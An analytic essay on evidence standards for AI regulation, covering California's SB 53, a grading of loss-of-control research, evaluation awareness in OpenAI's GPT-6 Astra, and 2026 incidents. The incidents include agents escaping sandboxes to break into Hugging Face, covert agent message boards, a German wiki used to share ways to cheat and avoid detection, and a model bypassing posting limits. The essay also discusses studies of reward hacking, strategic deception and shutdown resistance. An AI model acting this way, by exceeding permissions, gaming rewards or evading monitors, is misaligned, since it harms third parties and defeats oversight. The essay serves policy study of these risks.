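Some companies fear that process rules will lead to substantive rules. They may be right, because legislators who learn of a danger are more likely to restrict it. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work.

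### The evidence dilemma

Both groups of researchers would demand more evidence for a more restrictive law, and both want incident reports. They disagree mainly about how concrete to be. The September statement ended with four milestones, including a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific dangerous capability, with policy responses. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague".

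The blueprint is still useful. People who disagree about whether a model will soon be able to help someone make a bioweapon may be able to agree on what to do if it can, and setting the standard of proof in advance makes it harder to shift later. But someone has to check whether the trigger has been met, so such a blueprint depends on the same tests and reports that Casper and colleagues want the law to require.

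Newsom's own advisers moved in that direction. After the veto he asked three academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had signed the September statement, to report on how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) does not adopt medicine's preference for randomised trials, because the science of testing AI is too immature. It counts predictions, simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as evidence alongside observed harm. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and collecting reports of harm after release. Bommasani, a lead author of both documents, later explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that policy can help produce evidence faster, so that governments are not "paralyzed"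 without it.

The International AI Safety Report, in which an international panel of experts reviews the research for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to a danger that arrives before that evidence is available.

Both risks are real, but their size depends on the law. A reporting duty with an expiry date would be hard to entrench, whereas a licensing agency acquires staff, a budget and licensed companies that benefit from keeping competitors out. Waiting is safer if the first serious failure is likely to be small, like a chatbot that insults people, because legislators can learn from it before much harm is done. They can't count on such a warning if the worst failures might come without smaller ones first.

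### The case for a high bar

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 essay in Homeland Security News Wire, defends a demanding standard of proof. It criticizes a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Its main objection is that once a calculation includes human extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks acceptable, however unlikely extinction may be.

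The decision threshold has this weakness. If the accident in the earlier example were a million times as bad, the $2 billion licensing law would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 2.5 million. So would many other laws, including some that contradicted each other. Nobody can tell a risk of one in 2.5 million from one of one in 25 million, so the formula no longer helps anyone choose.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider events that forecasters might use for comparison, such as the Industrial Revolution or accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these helps estimate the chance of building a superintelligent system or losing control of it. If they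 are right, no sound calculation supports a law justified only by a small chance of extinction.

Evidence can justify a law even when it is too weak to justify believing that the harm will occur. Suppose the prior probability of a $10 billion accident this year is one in 1,000, and new evidence is ten times as likely if such an accident is coming as if it isn't. The probability rises to about 1%, so a prediction that the accident will happen would almost certainly be wrong. But 1% is more than enough to justify the reporting law, which needed 0.4%, and far too little to justify the licensing law. It is sensible to require extraordinary evidence before believing an unlikely claim or accepting an extraordinary cost because of it.

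The essay's historical example also supports inexpensive investigation. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. They investigated because the possibility was serious, without first requiring an observed case or proof of harm. They could also rely on well-established physics, so inference deserved more trust here than it did with the heart-rhythm drugs. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a model is safe.

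Two essayists raised a different objection in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They have spent much of their careers on disputes over nuclear power and climate change, and do not claim expertise in AI. They see "no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment" in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. Misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it. They write that every prominent incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits, much as engineers push a prototype aircraft to extremes.

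The essayists are right that a failure under extreme conditions may never occur in ordinary use, which is a question of external validity. But their standard would exclude as evidence everything developers learn before release. If a prototype's wing breaks off in a test flight, an aviation regulator asks how close ordinary flights come to the test conditions, rather than waiting to see whether the wing also breaks off with passengers aboard. The essayists themselves accept that testing AI models under extreme conditions can show which safeguards commercial models need.

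They also complain that the debate gives far too much attention to extinction and too little to plausible catastrophes, especially ones that people cause by misusing AI. They point out that a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable, so extinction is the wrong standard. This makes the legislator's task easier, because a legislator who accepts it can leave the infinite stakes out of the calculation and still find good reasons for a law that imposes little burden.

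### California's second attempt

California chose mostly process regulation. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as stricter than SB 53, which leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement.

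In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature cited the report Newsom had commissioned and hearing testimony as signs that models' growing capabilities "could pose potential catastrophic risk". This is close to the evidence Newsom had asked for of where AI was heading. The legislature did not claim that an AI catastrophe had already happened. It also accepted that smaller companies' models might become dangerous later and that the state might then need another law.

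The law produces several kinds of evidence, and an unverified warning has a different effect on each:

| Provision | Evidence it produces | Can an unverified warning trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and reports on new models | Developers' own accounts of their plans and tests | No |
| Assessments of risks from developers' internal use of models | Developers' own tests and inferences, for the state | No |
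| Incident reports | Developers' accounts of observed events | Only once the developer discovers a qualifying incident |
| Whistleblower protection and internal reporting | Staff observations and suspicions | Yes, at large developers |

California's AI safety law requires developers to summarise a model's capabilities and intended uses before releasing it. Large developers must also summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers' safety frameworks must cover security and independent assessments, and that developers must review the frameworks every year. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives their self-reporting some credibility, but a company could honestly report the results of tests that miss the relevant risks.

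According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the bill requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office their assessments of internal use every three months.

Most of the incidents in the law's definition involve harm that has already happened. For example, a loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, counts if it causes death or injury. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A puzzling log file alone does not start the 15-day period, because someone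 at the company must first conclude that such deception happened.

Staff at Britain's Yellow Card scheme, by contrast, need many minor and doubtful reports to spot a pattern. California will receive far fewer and more serious reports, which saves officials' time but makes patterns harder to spot early. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office may choose whether to review their reports, while it must review those from developers.

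SB 53 supports unverified warnings mainly by protecting the company staff who raise them. It covers staff who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let staff raise such concerns anonymously. An employee needs only to believe in good faith that the information points to such a danger. The company must then give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response, and generally share the reports with its directors every quarter.

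Suppose a safety researcher suspects, but can't prove, that a model is hiding a dangerous ability during tests. Under the Admiralty code, her report might be rated F6. The company would still have to record her concern and tell her each month what it had done. But the law sets no standard for the investigation and doesn't require the company to delay a release until the investigation is finished. It also mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so a salesperson who noticed the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

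The California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal risk assessments and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more, because a rival or an opposing lawyer can't request the file. But independent researchers can't check the reports, and will have to rely on the anonymised summary that the office must publish each year.

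### Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, which address the main weakness of self-reporting because an auditor can verify a company's claims by comparing what it promised with what it did. Audits are less suited to sudden warnings. Bills in Illinois and New York that Bommasani and colleagues described in 2025 would have required annual audits. On that schedule, an employee's concern in February might not reach an auditor until November, after the model's release. An auditor who only checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan might also never learn of a danger the plan left out.

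Congress has considered both kinds of law. When Casper and colleagues surveyed federal proposals in February 2025, they found only drafts left over from the previous Congress. Senators introduced more later that year. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. This would produce test results that don't depend on the developer's word, but it would also restrict releases, so the case for it must be stronger than the case for a reporting law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who report a danger they reasonably believe exists, even if they turn out to be wrong.

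## Grading the research on loss of control of AI

Lawmakers who accept test results as evidence of a danger that has not yet occurred need a way to tell good tests from bad ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) presents one for the risk that developers lose control of an AI system. It grades 19 studies of eight properties, such as deception and self-preservation, that researchers think a system would need to escape control, and concludes that loss of control is "weakly plausible".

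Uuk and colleagues use that phrase to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so it does not mean that the event is unlikely. Three of the six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Critics could easily have dismissed an alarming verdict from them, so their moderate one is a little more credible.

The European Union could use such grades now, because its code of practice for developers of general-purpose models requires them to assess four systemic risks, and loss of control is among them. The paper covers only one version of that risk, in which a system resists correction because power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. It leaves out the possibility that people will gradually hand over decisions to systems they no longer understand.

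### From three questions to one label

Uuk and colleagues assessed each study's construct, content and external validity. Construct validity is whether the study measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a model that recognises an exam question may have worked out that it is in a test, or it may have seen the question in training. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, since a model that wins short online debates has shown only one kind of persuasion. External validity is whether the result would hold in real use.

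Three of the authors separately answered each question with one of three scores: reasonable, proceed with caution, or insufficient. The majority score stood. Some studies bear on more than one property and got separate scores for each, so there were 25 results to grade. The scores and the direction of the finding then determined a label:

| Scores on the three questions | Finding supports the property | Finding counts against it |
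|---|---|---|
| At least one "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |
| No "insufficient", mostly "caution" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| No "insufficient", at least two "reasonable" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |

A second set of rules combines the results for each property. A property is rated highly plausible if at least one study receives that label and no study with a usable score points the other way. It is rated weakly plausible if the best evidence is weak but mostly points toward plausibility. It is rated speculative if every study is speculative, or if the studies on the two sides roughly balance. The same rules apply in reverse to the implausible labels.

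### One study, step by step

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues tested leading models for situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances, and the models failed the tasks. Two of the three raters scored the study's construct validity as "reasonable", and two scored its content validity as "reasonable". All three scored its external validity as "caution". The study's label is "highly implausible" because it has two reasonable scores and no insufficient one, and its finding counts against the models having situational awareness.

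This was the only one of the 25 results to receive a "highly" label. The label would have dropped to "weakly implausible" if any one rater had answered "caution" instead of "reasonable" on either question.

Five other studies dealt with situational awareness. Two were weakly against it, two were weakly in favour, and one was speculative but in favour. The two weak studies in favour were enough to prevent a verdict of "highly implausible", so Uuk and colleagues settled on "weakly implausible". However, under their rules a property is speculative if the two sides have roughly equal numbers of weak studies, and they don't define "roughly". Someone else could apply the same rules to three studies against and two in favour and conclude "speculative".

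### The eight verdicts

The raters knew that other people might have scored the studies differently, so they also worked out what a stricter and a more generous rater might have concluded:

| Property | Results | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and running copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
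| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but not later use) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score it) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
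| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to get some result) | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Strategic deception has the most evidence and is the only property that stays weakly plausible under strict scoring. But in most of the experiments, researchers told the model to pursue a goal that deception would serve, or strongly nudged it in that direction, so the experiments don't show how often a model would deceive unprompted. Uuk and colleagues also cite Summerfield and colleagues' warning that researchers may be reading human strategies into models, as some did in the 1970s with apes learning language.

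The more surprising of the two results on reward hacking comes from Denison and colleagues, who trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own rewards, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training failed to eliminate the behavior. The evidence on self-preservation is harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in scenarios where they faced shutdown and could achieve their goals only through harmful action. Models that took such action may simply have been solving the problem they were given, rather than trying to preserve themselves.

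All three raters gave the same score in 60% of cases. They would have agreed in about half of cases if they had scored at random in the same proportions, because almost four-fifths of their individual scores were "caution". The raters could also read AI-generated criticisms of each study, so some of their agreement may have come from this shared source. Their disagreements were mostly small, and one rater chose "reasonable" while another chose "insufficient" in only two of 75 cases.

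### What one bad score does

Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. All three raters scored the study's construct validity as insufficient, partly because the models might have recognised public benchmark questions that were in their training data. Under the grading rule, that score made the study "speculative", the same label that a study with the same fault and the opposite finding would have received. Uuk and colleagues concede in a footnote that the rule can discard information in this way, and ask readers to consider the direction of speculative findings too.

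For a whole property, the rule works as an admission rule, because any number of speculative studies that agree are still rated "speculative" together. For example, five teams might look for a property with a prior probability of 10%, and each might find signs of it that are 1.5 times as likely if the property is real as if it isn't. If the results are independent, together they raise the probability to 46%. If all five teams used questions that the models had memorised, the studies share one fault and count for little more than a single study, which would raise the probability only to 14%. The label is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which one applies. GRADE, by contrast, lowers the rating for a fault but keeps the estimated effect.

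"Speculative" also covers properties with decent evidence on both sides. Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could replicate themselves without human help. Black and colleagues tested the separate skills that replication would require and found that models fell short. The raters thought both studies measured the right thing, but because the results conflict, autonomous replication is rated "speculative", just like a property nobody has tested properly.

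All four results that became speculative had supported the property in question. This is only weak evidence of a bias against alarming findings, because 20 of the 25 results supported the property, and four results picked at random would all support it 38% of the time.

Under these rules, stricter scoring can also lead to a more confident conclusion. Situational awareness moves from "weakly implausible" to "highly implausible" under strict scoring, probably because a strict rater would mark the two weak studies in favour as insufficient, leaving no evidence to weigh against Phuong and colleagues' result.

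### Evidence that nobody can responsibly collect

No result in the paper got a reasonable score for external validity. Twenty-four got "caution" and one got "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues think that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. To show that a model can replicate itself in the real world, a researcher would have to let it take over outside computers, pay for more and evade the people trying to stop it, so a successful experiment would cause the kind of accident it was meant to warn about.

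Other dangers are much easier to test realistically. A researcher who suspects that a hiring model discriminates can send it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and this test is very close to how an employer would use the model.

A uniform standard of proof favours action on dangers that are easy to test. Suppose two equally harmful dangers each have a 20% chance of being real. For the first, the best feasible test is 20 times as likely to come out positive if the danger is real as if it is not. For the second, it is only three times as likely. If both tests come out positive, the probabilities rise to 83% and 43%. A regulator who acts only above 80% will deal with the first danger and ignore the second, even if both are real, and researchers cannot change that by working harder. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should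 act whenever the probability is above about 5%, and so should have acted on both.

Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk. This could reward vagueness, since anyone can claim that their favourite catastrophe is too dangerous to test. A regulator can guard against this by asking what evidence a responsible researcher could have collected. The absence of evidence that was impossible to obtain doesn't count for or against a claim, but a claim deserves less patience if somebody could easily have tested it and nobody did.

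By that standard, the ceiling justifies only some of the low scores. To earn a reasonable score, a study should cover several model families, vary its prompts and check whether the models detected that they were being tested, none of which is dangerous. The persuasion experiment had a fairly uniform group of participants, and recruiting a more varied group would have put nobody at risk.

The limits on realistic testing also apply to reassuring results. Phuong and colleagues' study received only a "caution" rating for external validity, so it provides little evidence about how the same models would perform with fewer constraints.

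### Models that suspect a test

Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, and they describe the models in those studies as a generation old. Their assessment of situational awareness has become outdated fastest. Testers now often report evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness in which a model recognizes that it is being tested.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model so far, on 3 September 2026. To estimate how Astra would behave, the company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

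Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found much higher rates in scenarios it invented. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. The rate for GPT-5.5, an older model, was 27.7%.

These figures don't prove that the 2025 verdict was wrong about the models it covered. A model might also suspect a test everywhere, even in real work, and then its suspicion wouldn't help it recognise a test. But Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation four or five times as often in Apollo's scenarios as in OpenAI's replays of real tasks. This suggests that Astra can partly tell the two apart, although the two organisations may have measured awareness differently.

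The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, calls evaluation awareness an important limitation of its work because models may change their behaviour when they notice a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also examined separately whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so.

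A model may notice a test without mentioning it. Testers usually look for awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in an unusual style, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model that can control its written reasoning this well might also be able to leave out any suspicion that it is being tested.

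Training can make tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, less reliable. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* describes an earlier joint study of ways to reduce scheming. Models often became more aware of being evaluated, which can suppress visible scheming without changing their aims.

Some evidence favours Astra. In the replayed tasks, a monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, the reduction was 57%. So voiced suspicion doesn't explain why Astra did better, though unvoiced suspicion still might. OpenAI also showed Sol pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of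 the time, not far from the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

### What a passed test is worth

The effect of evaluation awareness is easy to calculate if we assume some rates. Let a be the chance that a misaligned model recognises a test, and assume that it then always behaves well. Let m be the chance that it passes without recognising the test. The chance that it passes is

a + (1 − a) × m

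If a well-aligned model always passes, this is also the likelihood ratio of a pass. With a prior probability of misalignment of 10%, and a test that catches nine out of ten misaligned models that don't recognise it (so m is 0.1), the results are:

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 1.1% |
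| 9.6% | 0.19 | 2.0% |
| 50.6% | 0.56 | 5.8% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 10% |

The middle rows use the rates at which Astra voiced suspicion in OpenAI's replays and in Apollo's scenarios at the maximum setting. These rates are stand-ins, because nobody knows how often a misaligned model would recognise a test and hide its intentions. Still, the difference is large enough to change a decision. At the same threshold of about 5%, a company that trusted the test completely would release the model at 1.1%, but it should wait at 5.8%.

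Running the test again may not help. If the model has an independent 50.6% chance of recognising each test, ten passes in a row would make misalignment very unlikely. But if something about the design reveals that it is a test, a model that recognises it once will recognise it every time. Even a thousand passes would then leave the probability of misalignment at about 5.3%, so a different test would be more useful than another thousand runs.

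Apollo drew the same conclusion about its own results. In one of its simulations, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo thinks such low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed high evaluation awareness and testing lasted only three days. OpenAI suggests that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated like tests whose answers it saw in training.

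Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue more generally that two systems with identical results may call for different decisions, depending on how the evidence was produced. Their example is two hospitals that report 94% accuracy for the same diagnostic system. One introduced it at random, so it can compare results with and without the system, while the other let doctors use it whenever they liked. The evidence about two models with no recorded misconduct may differ in the same way if only one of them suspected it was being tested.

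Evaluation awareness also makes bad results weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. But Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence about real use.

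As a rough example, if sound models fail a test 10% of the time because they think nothing is at stake, and misaligned ones fail 45% of the time, a failure raises the probability that a model is misaligned from 10% to only 33%. That is still far above the threshold. A model that attacks only what it thinks is simulated can still do real damage, because it may be wrong. The institute also points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

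### The case for grading anyway

Even a crude grading system makes people compare a claim with the test behind it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend asking what exactly the claim is, what the test measured, and whether the two match. The guide uses the same three kinds of validity as Uuk and colleagues, who took them from the longer paper behind it. The guide also covers whether results agree with an accepted standard and what effects the test has when people use it. Uuk and colleagues dropped the comparison because no accepted standard exists for properties like deception.

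The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right, and some developers have cited high scores as proof of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues assess how well GPQA supports three increasingly broad claims about a model. They find that it mostly supports the claim that the model can answer such multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The claim that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence, such as tests in medicine or engineering and open-ended questions. GPQA largely fails to support the claim that the model can reason at graduate level in general, because it includes no logic puzzles or philosophy and nobody has shown that its scores predict performance on such tasks.

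Even if GPQA is a good test, a score on it is good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one. A fixed ranking of methods can't show this difference because it would rank testing the same in both cases.

Readers can check OpenAI's claims about Astra in the same way. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "our most aligned model" and cites a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model very difficult hacking problems and includes an easier target that the model has no permission to attack. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

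This is good evidence for the narrow claim that Astra left the planted targets alone. The claim that Astra behaves better than Sol has fair support, because Astra also did better in several other tests and in the replayed tasks. But the test gives little support to the broad claim that Astra stays within its permissions. In the British institute's simulations, which also involved difficult hacking problems, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions left internet access open. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra could pass many of the published tests without being aligned at all. That is possible, and it is a reason to doubt the tests, but it is not evidence that Astra is misaligned.

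OpenAI now accepts much of this. It warns in its system card that a rate of zero on the planted targets "does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. But it expanded its account of these limits only on 9 September, six days after the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, called Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and did not mention evaluation awareness.

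Salaudeen and colleagues propose requiring developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone deploys their AI systems in a critical field such as healthcare. A similar rule for the most capable models would have required OpenAI to explain the limits of its tests before customers began using Astra.

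## The 2026 incidents at AI companies: what was known before it was verified

OpenAI modelled its test with planted targets on a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that can use tools and carry out a task without step-by-step instructions. Between 16 July and 4 September the public learned of this attack and of three other cases in which agents had gone beyond what their developers intended:

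| Incident | When it began | When the company noticed | When the public learned | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI gives no date | During limited internal use | 20 July, from OpenAI | At least several weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July; OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
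| Anthropic's three breaches | April | In a later review of past tests | 30 July, from Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest |
| German wiki | May | Weeks before 4 September, according to two insiders | 4 September, from outside researchers | More than three months |

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. Entrants to the public benchmark it was working on were instructed to post results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions and posted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other people had already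 seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor, and restored limited access several weeks before it published this account. Its staff had seen behaviour that its existing tests had missed, so the six-rank hierarchy for AI oversight, which places observed reality above testing, would have supported the pause.

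OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. On the day it published that statement, its security staff were finding evidence that other agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement may still be true, because it concerns one model under one monitor. But OpenAI later acknowledged that it had mainly monitored the reasoning of agents that staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to research work such as tests. Its staff were therefore unlikely to notice misconduct in that work.

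### Three warnings before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found each other through a shared internal service and turned it into a message board. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first message to 12 May, during earlier training, and describes what its staff saw after that:

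| Date | Who knew | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | Sightings of an agent using the board, and of forbidden internet access | Evaluations continued |
| 27 June | On-call security staff | An automated alert, which they traced to agents using the board and probing the network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | An alert after the service failed, and proof that someone had taken control of it | Took the service offline and repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July |
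| 16–17 July | OpenAI, as a customer | Hugging Face's announcement that an unknown attacker had broken in | Asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Both companies | A new alert, then stolen credentials that matched in the two investigations | Stopped the test; OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

All of this evidence from before 16 July ranked near the top of the hierarchy, because staff had directly observed agents doing forbidden things on real company systems. Someone could classify these observations as testing, since they happened during training and evaluation, but that would lower them only from first to third. Hugging Face's announcement was an external source for OpenAI. The match on 20 July was independent verification, because each company had found the same credentials without knowing what the other had.

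The team in May saw the behaviour, but Lu and Bengio (2026) conclude in *AI Safety* that nobody grasped its significance or connected it to a wider risk. On 27 June, staff investigated, correctly identified what the agents were doing, and decided that it did not justify stopping the test. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

In July the problem was communication. OpenAI writes that neither the message board nor its importance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The people who responded on 5 July treated the episode as a break-in to one service and repaired that service. A day after the tests resumed, the agents set up a new board.

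A short pause in June would have been easy to justify. Suppose that stopping the test for a day would have cost $50,000 and an attack on another company would cost $10 million. Preventing the attack would then be worth a day's pause if the chance of one was above about 0.5%. Agents that had already ignored limits on their network access surely posed a greater risk than that, though a pause would have helped only if someone had used the day to close the gap. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

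It is harder to say whether the on-call staff were careless, because OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts they had handled that month or how many had turned out to be harmless. If agents in hacking tests triggered such alerts every day, this one would have looked ordinary.

### The wiki and Anthropic's old records

DseWiki is a little-used German wiki for programmers that anybody can edit. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, describes more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents used about 3,700 names over six weeks.

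A moderator noticed the pages in June and began deleting them, more than two months before the public heard of the misconduct, but had no obvious way of knowing whose agents were responsible. Researchers from Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the pages in late August while searching the web for stray agents. They had to infer who owned the agents. About half had names that suggested OpenAI, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and people from OpenAI had visited the site. TechSpot noted that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution.

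The names alone were weak evidence, because a prankster could also have chosen them. The other clues made a prank much less likely, and OpenAI soon confirmed that the agents were its own. Inference ranks fifth of six in the hierarchy, but it gave the right answer here, when the only better evidence belonged to a company that had not published it.

It is still unclear when OpenAI learned of the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. SiliconANGLE reports that the visits came after the activity had ended, which would make them weaker evidence of who stopped it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. After the Hugging Face attack,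 two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it had refused to answer.

Before the story came out, OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not been allowed to review. That would be a reasonable answer from a company that knew nothing about the subject, but if the insiders were right, OpenAI had better evidence than the researchers and could have said whether its agents had used the site.

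Anthropic discovered its models' breaches only by reviewing past tests. On 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations in tests dating back to April. Lu and Bengio explain that the agents were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

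### Did anyone reject a warning for lack of verification?

These accounts contain no clear case of an evidence hierarchy causing a failure. OpenAI's team in May saw something and did not understand it. On 27 June the on-call staff verified the alert but misjudged its importance. In early July, the leaders who needed to know about the message board either did not hear about it or did not take it in. Anthropic did not see its breaches until it looked for them. OpenAI knew about the wiki and did not tell the public. None of these failures counts against the hierarchy, because a company without one could have failed in the same ways.

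The closest thing to a rejected warning concerns OpenAI's investigation after the attack. Four people told Reuters that some investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Reuters does not report that anyone objected because the evidence was too weak, and companies have other reasons to limit an investigation, such as the fear that its findings will be used against them in court.

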